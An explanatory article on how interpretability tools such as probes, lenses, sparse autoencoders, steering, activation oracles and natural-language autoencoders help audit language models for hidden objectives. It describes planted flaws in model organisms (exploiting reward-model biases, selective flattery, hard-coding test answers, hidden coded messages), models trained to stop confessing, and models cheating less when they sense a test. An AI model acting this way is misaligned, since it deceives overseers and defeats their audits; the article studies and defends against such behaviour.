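# The practical capability of interpretability methods for auditing large AI models

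## What it means to audit a model from the inside

An alignment audit investigates whether an AI model has behaviours or aims that its developers did not intend. Auditors can question the model as any user would, and they can also examine the computation that produces its answers. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network in terms people can understand. The usual safety test gives a model tasks and checks the answers for bad behaviour. A model can pass that test by giving answers that satisfy the graders while having an aim its developers would reject. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this being "right for the wrong reasons". Interpretability might expose such an aim, but how often it does so in practice, and how often plain questioning would have worked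 as well, are empirical questions.

### From text to activations

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text. It first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One of Meta's Llama models, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, where each layer adjusts them in turn. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Many papers, including *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), use the word "representation" instead.

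Each layer adds two terms to what it receives. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024):

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the activation for token $i$ at layer $l$. The term $a_i^l$ comes from the attention component, which brings in information from the same and earlier positions in the text, and $f_i^l$ comes from a feed-forward component, which processes each position separately. Each layer adds to the running state rather than replacing it, so information from an early layer may still be readable many layers later, though later layers can also overwrite it. After the last layer, the model converts the final state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs again. A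 300-token reply takes 300 runs, and the user sees only the tokens.

An auditor can read a model's activations to find what information is present at some point in the network, or change them to find what the network relies on. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate the second method with two prompts, one about where the Eiffel Tower is and one about where the Colosseum is. If an experimenter copies an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run and the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation carried the information that decided the answer. Reading activations alone cannot show this, because a network may hold information that it never uses.

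### What access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the terms most of the field now uses. Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor train the model further and see its activations, its weights (the numbers set during training, which stay fixed while the model runs) and its gradients (which measure how a small change in one number would alter the output). Between the two, a developer might reveal the probability of each output token, or let auditors run any computation they like on the developer's machines without copying the weights.

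Casper and colleagues classify information about how a model was developed separately, as "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal findings. The distinction matters because an auditor can have all of a model's weights and still lack the document that explains its behaviour. Of the four teams in Anthropic's exercise, only the one without the training data failed.

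*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. It lists three strengths of black-box auditing: anyone can easily repeat the queries, the method needs no theory of the system's inner workings, and the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Later evidence has most challenged the claim about faithfulness.

### Whether there is a flaw, what it is, and what caused it

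Auditors may want to know whether the target model (the model under investigation) has a flaw, what the flaw is, or what caused it. Much confusion about the value of interpretability comes from treating these questions as one. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on training models to report their own objectives, distinguishes detecting that a model has a misaligned objective from stating what that objective is, and notes that probes address only detection. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one chosen property, so someone must already have thought of that property.

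*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, two of which are forms of secret flattery. Some of the models flatter every user. An automated auditor with only a chat window found this reliably, as one would expect, since the flattery appears in ordinary replies. Other models give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. An auditor who never mentions an employer gets ordinary feedback and may well report that the model has no flaw. The automated auditor rarely found this behaviour through chat, and none of the white-box tools helped.

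An auditor who notices that the selective flatterer is oddly kind in a few conversations knows that something is wrong, but still has to find the rule (praise for people from one company), which is most of the work. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, an essay on measuring progress in the field, attributes almost all the work of an audit to forming the hypothesis. Testing a hypothesis is comparatively easy. For example, one behaviour planted in AuditBench is cheating on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. An interpretability tool surfaced signs of competitive programming formats, but the automated auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

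An auditor can describe a model's behaviour perfectly without knowing its cause. A model might flatter because its training examples contained flattery, or because it has learned to produce whatever scores well with a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings and whose scores steer training. Removing the flattering examples would address the first cause but might leave the second untouched. Anthropic built its exercise around this difference. Its researchers taught a model a list of 52 invented reward-model biases, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, and trained it to exploit most of them. The model then exploited the remaining ones too. An auditor who correctly reported that the model puts chocolate in omelettes could not have predicted the other 51 quirks from that finding.

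### Why outputs may not settle the matter

A model's account of itself is weak evidence, because training can change the account without changing the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often confessed to a planted behaviour when asked, so they trained them further until confessions became much rarer, and the behaviours remained. Nobody knows whether a model that came to hide something without such training would hide it in the same way.

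Another difficulty is that some flaws appear only in rare contexts. One AuditBench behaviour, inserting coded messages about the welfare of AI systems, appears only when the model treats its task as producing synthetic data. Casper and colleagues argue that there are too many possible inputs for any auditor to cover, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and these guesses are unreliable for finding backdoors (behaviours that a particular trigger sets off). White-box access helps only to a limited extent. A network computes activations only for the input it is given, so an auditor who never supplies the trigger may be reading activations that show no sign of the flaw. Several of the tools in AuditBench drew their activations from 50 generic prompts, which may be part of why they missed the selective flatterer. Gradients are more directly useful because they can guide a search for inputs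 that cause a failure.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deception, warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear benign throughout an evaluation and behave differently afterwards. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists models adjusting their behaviour under test among the pressures on oversight that are already visible.

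Measurements of the effect are recent, and their results differ. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that invites cheating, but in only 7% once the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Stating that the agent was under evaluation produced no significant change, but naming the right or wrong objective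 of the test changed results substantially, in opposite directions. The two findings may be compatible, since the line in peralice's prompt also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Either way, outputs in a test show how a model handles that test, and conclusions about ordinary use need separate evidence.

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, the full UK AISI report, and judged white-box methods a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Taylor adds that flaws a model has no introspective awareness of, such as isolated backdoors, are usually much harder to catch. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* argues that standard machine-learning techniques deal better with flaws that show readily in behaviour, so there may be little reason to examine the model's internals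 for those. The case for using interpretability in audits therefore rests mostly on flaws that are hard to see from outside.

### Planted flaws and the auditing game

Testing a method for finding hidden flaws requires somebody who already knows what the flaws are. Researchers therefore train models to have a known flaw and call them model organisms. In an auditing game, investigators who do not know the flaw try to find it.

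A 2021 proposal describes a version of the auditing game for language models, played by three people. A judge writes a specification of intended behaviour, which can be as basic as completing text the way an average person on the internet would. An attacker then produces a model that violates the specification as badly as the attacker thinks it can without being noticed. The auditor can inspect the model's internals, but not its training data or the unmodified original, and has to describe the violation. The judge scores that description. For example, if the attacker trained the model on media from one side of politics and the auditor reports only that it brings up politics too often, the score is medium-low, because the auditor noticed an effect of the training but missed the political slant.

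The proposal lets the auditor run the model and observe its behavior, because interpretability tools should have to be useful even when other methods are allowed. The attacker must therefore plant a flaw that ordinary testing will not find. If this proves too hard, the judge can restrict the auditor's test material, for instance to text from Reddit, while the flaw appears only on other text. Much interpretability work finds something interesting in a network. The proposal aims instead at worst-case performance, because an audit needs a method that catches whatever is wrong with the network.

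The proposal's longer-term aim was to automate the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues now do this with an investigator agent, a language model that audits the target by itself using a given set of tools. They ran it 16 times for each combination of target and tool set.

Because the planted flaw is known, an auditing game can measure whether an auditor's findings are real. It can also measure what the auditor misses, which is rarely possible in audits of ordinary models. But the games are less realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their models were produced by narrow additional training, which tends to alter a small and readable part of a network, so flaws that develop more diffusely may be harder to find. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* also warns that a field that validates its tools only on model organisms could end up with tools that don't work on other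 models.

### Uplift, and what to compare a tool with

A tool can produce true and interesting output without making anyone a better auditor. Uplift measures whether it does. It is the gain in an investigator's success when a tool becomes available, against the same investigator on the same targets without it:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with the tool}) - P(\text{success without it})$$

Uplift can be negative. The AuditBench agent named the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, but in only 22.3% with a tool that pushes the target's activations towards honesty, an uplift of minus 13 percentage points. The altered models often reported misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

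The measured benefit of an interpretability tool depends on what it is compared with. On the group of AuditBench models that was easiest to audit, white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% with plain chat to 46.9%, a modest gain. On the same models, a tool that used a helper model to write many varied text openings for the target to continue reached 86.6% without any access to the internals. An auditor choosing between tools needs this second comparison, especially since white-box access is harder to obtain.

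Anthropic's researchers had the same problem in their own exercise. The best team had found the decisive training documents by prompting the model with a sentence about "potentially concerning behaviors" and examining the internal features that became active. The researchers later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, with the same sentence as the query, turned up those documents equally well, although the team's result had looked like the extraction of hidden knowledge. Interpretability kept an advantage on the harder task of explaining why the model put chocolate in one omelette recipe. Searching the data with the recipe returned other recipes, whereas the features active while the model wrote it included some about reward-model biases, and switching those on and off changed whether the chocolate appeared.

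Someone deciding whether a particular model is fit for release needs to know how often an auditing method would have caught a flaw, which makes success rates harder to dispute as a goal for audits than for research. A commenter on the *Numbers-Go-Up* essay objected that great science produces new ways of describing its subject, which nobody can score against the old ones, and that chasing a metric steers researchers away from them. The essay's author replied that solving a problem no one else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real, and *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* defends this position at length.

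Five kinds of evidence bear on that question. Scores for individual tools can show that the information is present and legible, but not that an auditor would know how to interpret it. Blinded audits by people test the whole job, from first suspicion to final explanation, but they involve few teams, and a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer. Automated audits can be repeated hundreds of times and measure uplift directly, but they depend on planted flaws and on the skill of the investigator agent. Tests on behaviour that nobody planted can show whether a method also works on flaws that training produces by accident, though there is usually no complete list of those flaws to check against. Reports from audits of real models come closest to the intended use. They can show that a method once found something that mattered, but not that the method was needed, unless someone also ran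 the audit without it.

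## The tools that read a model's internals

A single activation in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers, and people can learn little by reading them directly. Interpretability tools convert the list into something an auditor can use, such as a score, a ranking of words, a set of labelled features or a paragraph of English. Some tools test only for what the auditor already suspects, while others can reveal things the auditor wasn't looking for. The tools with the most detailed output are also the hardest to check.

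### Probes

A probe tests for one property that a researcher has chosen in advance. To build a probe for "this text is in Spanish", the researcher runs the target model on some texts that are in Spanish and some that are not, saves an activation from the same layer each time, and trains a classifier to separate the two groups. The usual choice is a linear classifier:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

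Here $h$ is the activation, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The classifier multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the function $\sigma$ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. The auditor sees one score per activation and chooses the score above which to look more closely. The calculation takes so little compute that a probe can run on every token a model processes.

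A probe's high score shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it, as *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, points out. A probe can also learn the wrong feature from its labelled examples. If the dishonest statements in a training set are longer than the honest ones, a probe for dishonesty may detect length instead, and it will look accurate until someone tests it on text without that pattern.

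### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The last step in a language model multiplies the final activation by an output matrix, $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every possible next token. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step early, to an activation from a middle layer $l$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U \, \text{norm}(h_l)$$

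The function "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its output matrix. The auditor sees a ranked list of tokens, which are roughly what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. The method needs no training or labelled examples, since the matrix is already part of the model.

*J-Space* tries this on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, with a prompt about "the animal that spins webs". To give the number of legs, the model must first identify the animal as a spider. In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gives generic words such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26 of 34, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

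The logit lens does badly in earlier layers because a network also changes how it represents information from one layer to the next, and the output matrix is only suited to the final layer's format. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this representational drift, and reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions on some models, such as BLOOM and GPT Neo. The tuned lens adds a translation for each layer, which researchers train to make the read-out match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This makes the read-outs smoother, but it is an awkward goal for an audit because the auditor can already see the final answer and wants the steps that led to it.

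Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output when a prompt requires an unstated intermediate step. Their own lens corrects for drift in another way. They take an activation at layer $l$ and position $t$ in a text, and calculate how a small change to each of its numbers would alter the final-layer activation at that position and at every later one. A table of such sensitivities is called a Jacobian matrix. They then average these tables over many positions in a thousand prompts:

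$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average matrix before applying the usual last step:

$$\text{JLens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ leaves the activation unchanged. On any one prompt, the Jacobian reflects both the words an activation generally disposes the model to say and how that particular context uses them. Averaging is meant to keep only the general part. Because the average includes later positions, the list can contain words that the model is not about to say but could say if the context called for them. On the spider prompt, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first in layers 22 to 24, where the logit lens showed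 nothing relevant.

Each word in the list corresponds to a direction in activation space, so researchers can also test whether the word affects the model's output. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, its answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps often fail, however. In a systematic test of concepts such as countries, they produced the appropriate new answer in 76 of 192 trials at ordinary strength and in 101 at double strength.

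The Jacobian lens can show only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, shows up as two separate words that the auditor has to put together. The lens produces a list of words without showing how they relate, so an auditor who reads "spider", "legs" and "eight" has to guess the sentence that connects them. Read-outs from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some later ones make no sense.

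At any moment, about 25 of the lens's directions are meaningfully active, and together they account for no more than 10% of the variation in an activation. Much of the rest may be routine processing such as grammar, but it could also include a flaw that the model is not disposed to put into words.

Part of the noise comes from the averaging. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in a text contribute sensitivities so erratic that they distort the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. The result is still one matrix per layer, so an auditor can use it in place of the original.

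### Sparse autoencoders

A lens can describe an activation only in the model's own vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder learns a separate vocabulary from the activations themselves. The need for one comes from what researchers call superposition: a model seems to represent many more concepts than an activation has numbers, so each number takes part in many concepts at once and means little alone. The autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, it computes

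$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

The first step turns the activation $h$ into a code $z$, which is much longer than $h$ but consists almost entirely of zeros. The second step rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from the code. Each entry in the code is a feature. Its value is the feature's strength, and the matching column of $W_d$ is the direction that the feature contributes to the activation. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, describes a common way of training them, with a loss of the form

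$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by $\lambda$, so the network learns to describe each activation with as few features as it can. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stresses that this requires only unlabelled activations, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for.

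Training produces features that have numbers but no names. To label a feature, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model and collects the passages where that feature is strongest. A person or another language model looks for what the passages have in common. If they are all recipes with chocolate in them, the label becomes "chocolate in recipes". The researcher can check the label by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations and seeing whether chocolate starts to appear in the model's output. An auditor examining a conversation sees a list of feature labels and strengths for each token.

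A feature's label summarizes the strongest cases, so it may fit the weaker ones badly. Missing features are a more serious problem for an audit, because nothing in the output reveals them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on general text and applied it to the Anthropic model that puts chocolate in omelettes to get a higher score from a reward model. The autoencoder had features for individual biases, including the chocolate, but auditing agents did not find the one they needed, a feature for the idea of reward-model bias. Early researchers on sparse autoencoders hoped for a complete list of a model's features, which would let someone guarantee the absence of, say, deception. Gaps like this one are a large part of why no such guarantee exists.

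### Steering

Probes, lenses and autoencoders can all be used without disturbing the model. Steering changes what the model does, by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs. In the simplest method, from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), a researcher writes two prompts that differ in the quality of interest, runs the model on both, and subtracts one activation from the other:

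$$v = h_l(\text{prompt}^+) - h_l(\text{prompt}^-), \qquad h_l \leftarrow h_l + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model the other way. When auditing Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic's researchers took the activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and subtracted those for a matched control prompt. Adding the result with a negative $\alpha$ let them see how the model behaved when it was less inclined to treat a situation as a test.

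Two prompts always differ in other ways too, such as wording, and the vector picks up those differences. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) therefore averages over hundreds of varied pairs, which tends to cancel incidental differences and keep what the pairs share. Averaging can't remove an unwanted difference that all the pairs share, so if every honest example is also more apologetic, the vector will partly represent apology. The paper also adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt, whereas the earlier method added it only at the start.

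The auditor sees a changed reply, which takes judgement to interpret. Weak steering may do nothing, and strong steering can make the model incoherent. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* found that changes at later layers had stronger effects, but that changing the last layer reliably broke the model's syntax. Even a fluent reply comes from an altered model, which may do things the original never would. This is how steering towards honesty led the AuditBench agent to pursue flaws that were not there.

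### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Developers usually make a model by training an earlier version further, and an auditor may have access to both. Model diffing looks for what the further training changed. In one form, the auditor gives the same prompt $x$ to both versions and subtracts the activations:

$$\delta(x) = h_{\text{after}}(x) - h_{\text{before}}(x)$$

Both versions process the same prompt, so subtracting one's activations from the other's removes most of the information about the prompt and leaves the effects of the training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested this on models they had trained to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. The difference could point to finance even when the prompt was unrelated to money.

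The difference is a list of numbers, so the auditor needs another tool to read it. With an earlier method, the Activation Difference Lens, the auditor adds the difference back into the model as a steering vector and reads the text it produces. The method works best close to the strength at which the model becomes incoherent, and finding that point took about 100 trial runs for each task. Karvonen and colleagues instead gave the difference to a second language model and asked it to describe what was happening. Auditors can also apply the same reading tool to both versions of the model and compare the results. Anthropic's researchers did this with the Jacobian lens and found that training a raw text predictor to be an assistant makes reactions such as safety concerns appear while the model is still reading the user's message.

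A difference between two versions of a model shows what changed, but not whether the change is a problem. This matters more with a commercial model, whose training altered thousands of things at once, than with a model organism, where researchers have trained in one odd behaviour. Narrow training leaves unusually readable traces, so Karvonen and colleagues used ordinary chat for half of the training data to compensate. A flaw that the earlier version already had will also mostly cancel out, along with the prompt.

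### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues make one by training a copy of the target. The auditor runs the target on a prompt, saves some activations, and writes a question to the oracle that begins with one placeholder token for each of them. After the oracle's second layer, the saved activation $v_i$ goes in on top of whatever the oracle has computed at placeholder $i$:

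$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The fraction scales the saved activation to length 1, and the factor in front gives it the same length as the oracle's own activation at that point. This rescaling lets the same oracle accept ordinary activations, differences between two models, or sparse autoencoder directions. The oracle then writes its answer as any language model would.

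The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the target was told to behave in a certain way during a conversation, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle must answer questions about the assistant's manner from the activations. The second consists of yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, the oracle must predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the activations it receives. Researchers can make as many examples of this third kind as they like without human labels, because the text supplies the answers. Training took 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

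None of the oracle's training examples involves a model with a hidden flaw. An audit therefore relies on the oracle to generalise from examples about pirates and film reviews to cases such as a secret word that the target has learned to hint at but never say. Karvonen and colleagues showed that this sometimes works, but they also warn that the oracle often guesses wrong because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

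The question itself can cause errors. If an auditor asks whether the model believes the user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without using the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, given activations from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, produced an explanation about memorable brand names.

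*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises a less obvious concern, which it calls text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text, as any reader could. The answer would be correct, but an auditor who already had the transcript would learn nothing new. The paper's improvements include better conversational training data, activations from several layers and positions at once, and training on text that the target model wrote. According to the paper, a better unsupervised training task would probably bring larger gains, but nobody has found one yet.

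### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without being given a question about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from two language models that both start as copies of the target model. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a token and writes four or five short passages about it. The second, the activation reconstructor, must reproduce the original activation from those passages alone. It has the same architecture as the target up to the layer the activation came from, followed by a learned linear map.

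The arrangement resembles a sparse autoencoder in which English text has replaced the code of features. The two models train together to reduce the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)} \left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $AV$ is the describing model, $z$ is a text it writes about the activation $h$, and $AR(z)$ is the activation that the rebuilding model produces from that text. Researchers usually report how much of the variation among activations, $V$, the reconstruction recovers. They call this share the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

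$$V = \mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = \frac{V - \mathcal{L}}{V}$$

Always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Training starts with a warm-up, because an untrained copy of the target has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word and responds to one with nonsense. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. The describing model learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the rebuilding model learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The warm-up alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

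Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward, does the rest. In the version for open models, the describing model writes several descriptions of each activation, and the rebuilding model converts each of them back into numbers. The reward for a description is

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert_2^2$$

The describing model shifts towards the descriptions that scored best in their group. In the same step, the rebuilding model learns from the same texts to reconstruct better. A further penalty keeps the describing model close to its warmed-up state so that it still writes English.

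### Why the description need not be true

The reward formula uses the text $z$ only as the input to the rebuilding model. The reward compares two lists of numbers and never checks the text against the world, the prompt or what the target model is doing. Any text that leads the rebuilding model to the right numbers earns a high reward, so in principle the text could be a private code. In some early runs without the warm-up, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction improved.

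*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes sufficient information from a faithful description. If a host asks a waiter to see to "the man with the champagne", the waiter may serve the right guest even if the man's glass holds sparkling water. Similarly, the autoencoder's training reward depends only on whether a description contains enough information to reconstruct the model's activation, not on whether the description is accurate.

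A natural language autoencoder can reconstruct activations almost as well as usual even when nearly all its claims are implausible. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a 2026 experiment with two autoencoders trained on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had the usual warm-up, while the other's used descriptions that Claude had been asked to make false. By the end of reinforcement learning, 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims were implausible, but its fraction of variance explained (FVE) was 0.68, against 0.70 for the first.

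The most likely explanation is that a small amount of true information is enough for most of the reconstruction. Even Claude's false descriptions nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a version whose warm-up used only the final paragraph, which describes that word, reached 0.67. False claims may also help directly. If the describing model makes the same kind of mistake about the same kind of text, the rebuilding model can learn to decode the mistake. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) identifies cases in which the reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim. This limits how well we can check a claim by deleting it and seeing whether the reconstruction gets worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

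The same researchers who trained on false statements also added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every description in the warm-up. Reinforcement learning removed it in fewer than 100 steps. The describing model has limited space, and a sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help tell them apart. The objective therefore discourages useless text, but it doesn't similarly discourage false text that is useful.

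Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, attributes the problem to training, which never tests a description against a rival account of the same activation. He used the rebuilding model of one released autoencoder as a judge. It picked the right description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the rival description differed only in a single false claim, it picked the right one 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That result, from 35 cases with a standard error of 6.7 points, is hard to distinguish from chance. Auditors usually face the second kind of choice, such as whether the model was planning to deceive the user or had merely noticed a mistake.

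The objective can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that even with the best possible rebuilding model, the expected error depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description:

$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert H - u \rVert_2^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert_2$$

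Here $H$ is an activation that fits the text $z$, scaled to length 1, $u$ is the rebuilding model's guess and $\mu(z)$ is the average of $H$. Suppose an activation can point left, right, up or down with equal probability. If it points left or right, the description "horizontal" is true and rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the expected error is 2 with or without the description. Lek and colleagues propose giving the rebuilding model a noisy copy of the activation to clean up with the help of the text. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" helps by favoring "right". On three open models, this slowed the growth of unsupported claims and kept much of the gain in useful information, though the new reward still doesn't require a claim to be true.

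Studies disagree about how longer training affects the accuracy of the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude autoencoders. Lek and colleagues saw the rate rise on three smaller open models, and in the Qwen experiment the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% even with the normal warm-up. The difference may come from model size or from how each group graded claims. Neither group found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more accurate.

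Another proposal, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, adds a second reward for getting facts right and reports success on one model. The check looks for exact matches with the source text, so it can catch an invented name. Auditors most want to rely on claims about what the model intends, but there is no source text to check those against.

The descriptions are still often right about the general subject, and auditors have learned to read them for that. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading for themes and confirming anything important by other means. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true than claims that appear once.

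### One activation through three tools

Suppose the target model is a selective flatterer like the one in AuditBench. A user mentions working at the favoured AI company and asks for feedback on a short story. The auditor takes the activation at the last token before the reply. The numbers, labels and text in this example are all invented, and the activation has four numbers instead of several thousand:

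$$h = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ -0.1,\ 0.7)$$

The auditor has a probe for flattery, with weights $w = (2, 0, 1, 3)$ and constant $b = -1$. The weighted sum is $1.0 + 0 - 0.1 + 2.1 = 3.0$. Adding the constant gives 2.0, and $\sigma(2.0)$ is 0.88, so the auditor concludes that a flattering reply is probably coming. The auditor can't tell from the score why the model would flatter the user, and an auditor who had never suspected flattery would not have had this probe.

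In a sparse autoencoder with six features, two are active, both with strength 0.7. Feature 2, labeled "AI companies", points in the direction $(0.71, 0.71, 0, 0)$, and feature 5, labeled "enthusiastic praise", points in the direction $(0, 0, 0, 1)$. Together they rebuild the activation as roughly $(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.7)$. The auditor now has two clues without having asked for either, but the list doesn't show whether they are related. The company feature might be active only because the user mentioned the company. The reconstruction also drops the $-0.1$ in the third place, so the auditor would never know if it had meant something.

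The natural-language autoencoder produces a short text: "Feedback on a short story by someone at an AI company. Warm praise follows because of where the user works. The user has a deadline on Friday." From this text, the rebuilding model produces $(0.6, 0.4, 0, 0.69)$, with a squared error of about 0.03, so the reward is close to its maximum of zero. The user never mentioned a deadline, which the auditor can discover by rereading the message. The second sentence states the rule the auditor is looking for, but it could equally be a guess that makes the text coherent, since the reward would be about as high either way. To test the rule, the auditor can send the same story several times with different employers and compare the replies. This test needs only a chat window, but without the description the auditor might not have thought of it.

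### How the tools developed

Probes are the oldest of these tools, but they required someone to name a property and collect examples of it. The logit lens removed that requirement in 2020 by using the model's own vocabulary, and the tuned lens of March 2023 was designed to make this work in earlier layers. Steering with contrasting prompts, from August 2023, was a way to test whether a model uses the information that can be read from it. The following month, researchers applied sparse autoencoders to language models to find concepts that no single token could name. By 2025 researchers were also comparing two versions of a model to separate the effects of training from everything else an activation contains.

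Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of features that someone must interpret. To spare auditors that work, researchers trained language models to answer questions about activations, first in 2024 and then, in December 2025, as general activation oracles. Training these models required questions with known answers, and a question can suggest its own answer. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural-language autoencoders, which don't need questions. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023, and Slava Chalnev arrived at one independently at about the same time as Anthropic.

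The Jacobian lens followed within about two months and, like earlier tools, produces short lists of words instead of sentences. It requires much less computation and doesn't use a second language model, which could introduce false claims. Researchers still use the older tools alongside the newer ones. When a natural-language autoencoder's output suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was ignoring a faulty calculator because it had already worked out the answer, Anthropic's researchers checked this using features from a sparse autoencoder.

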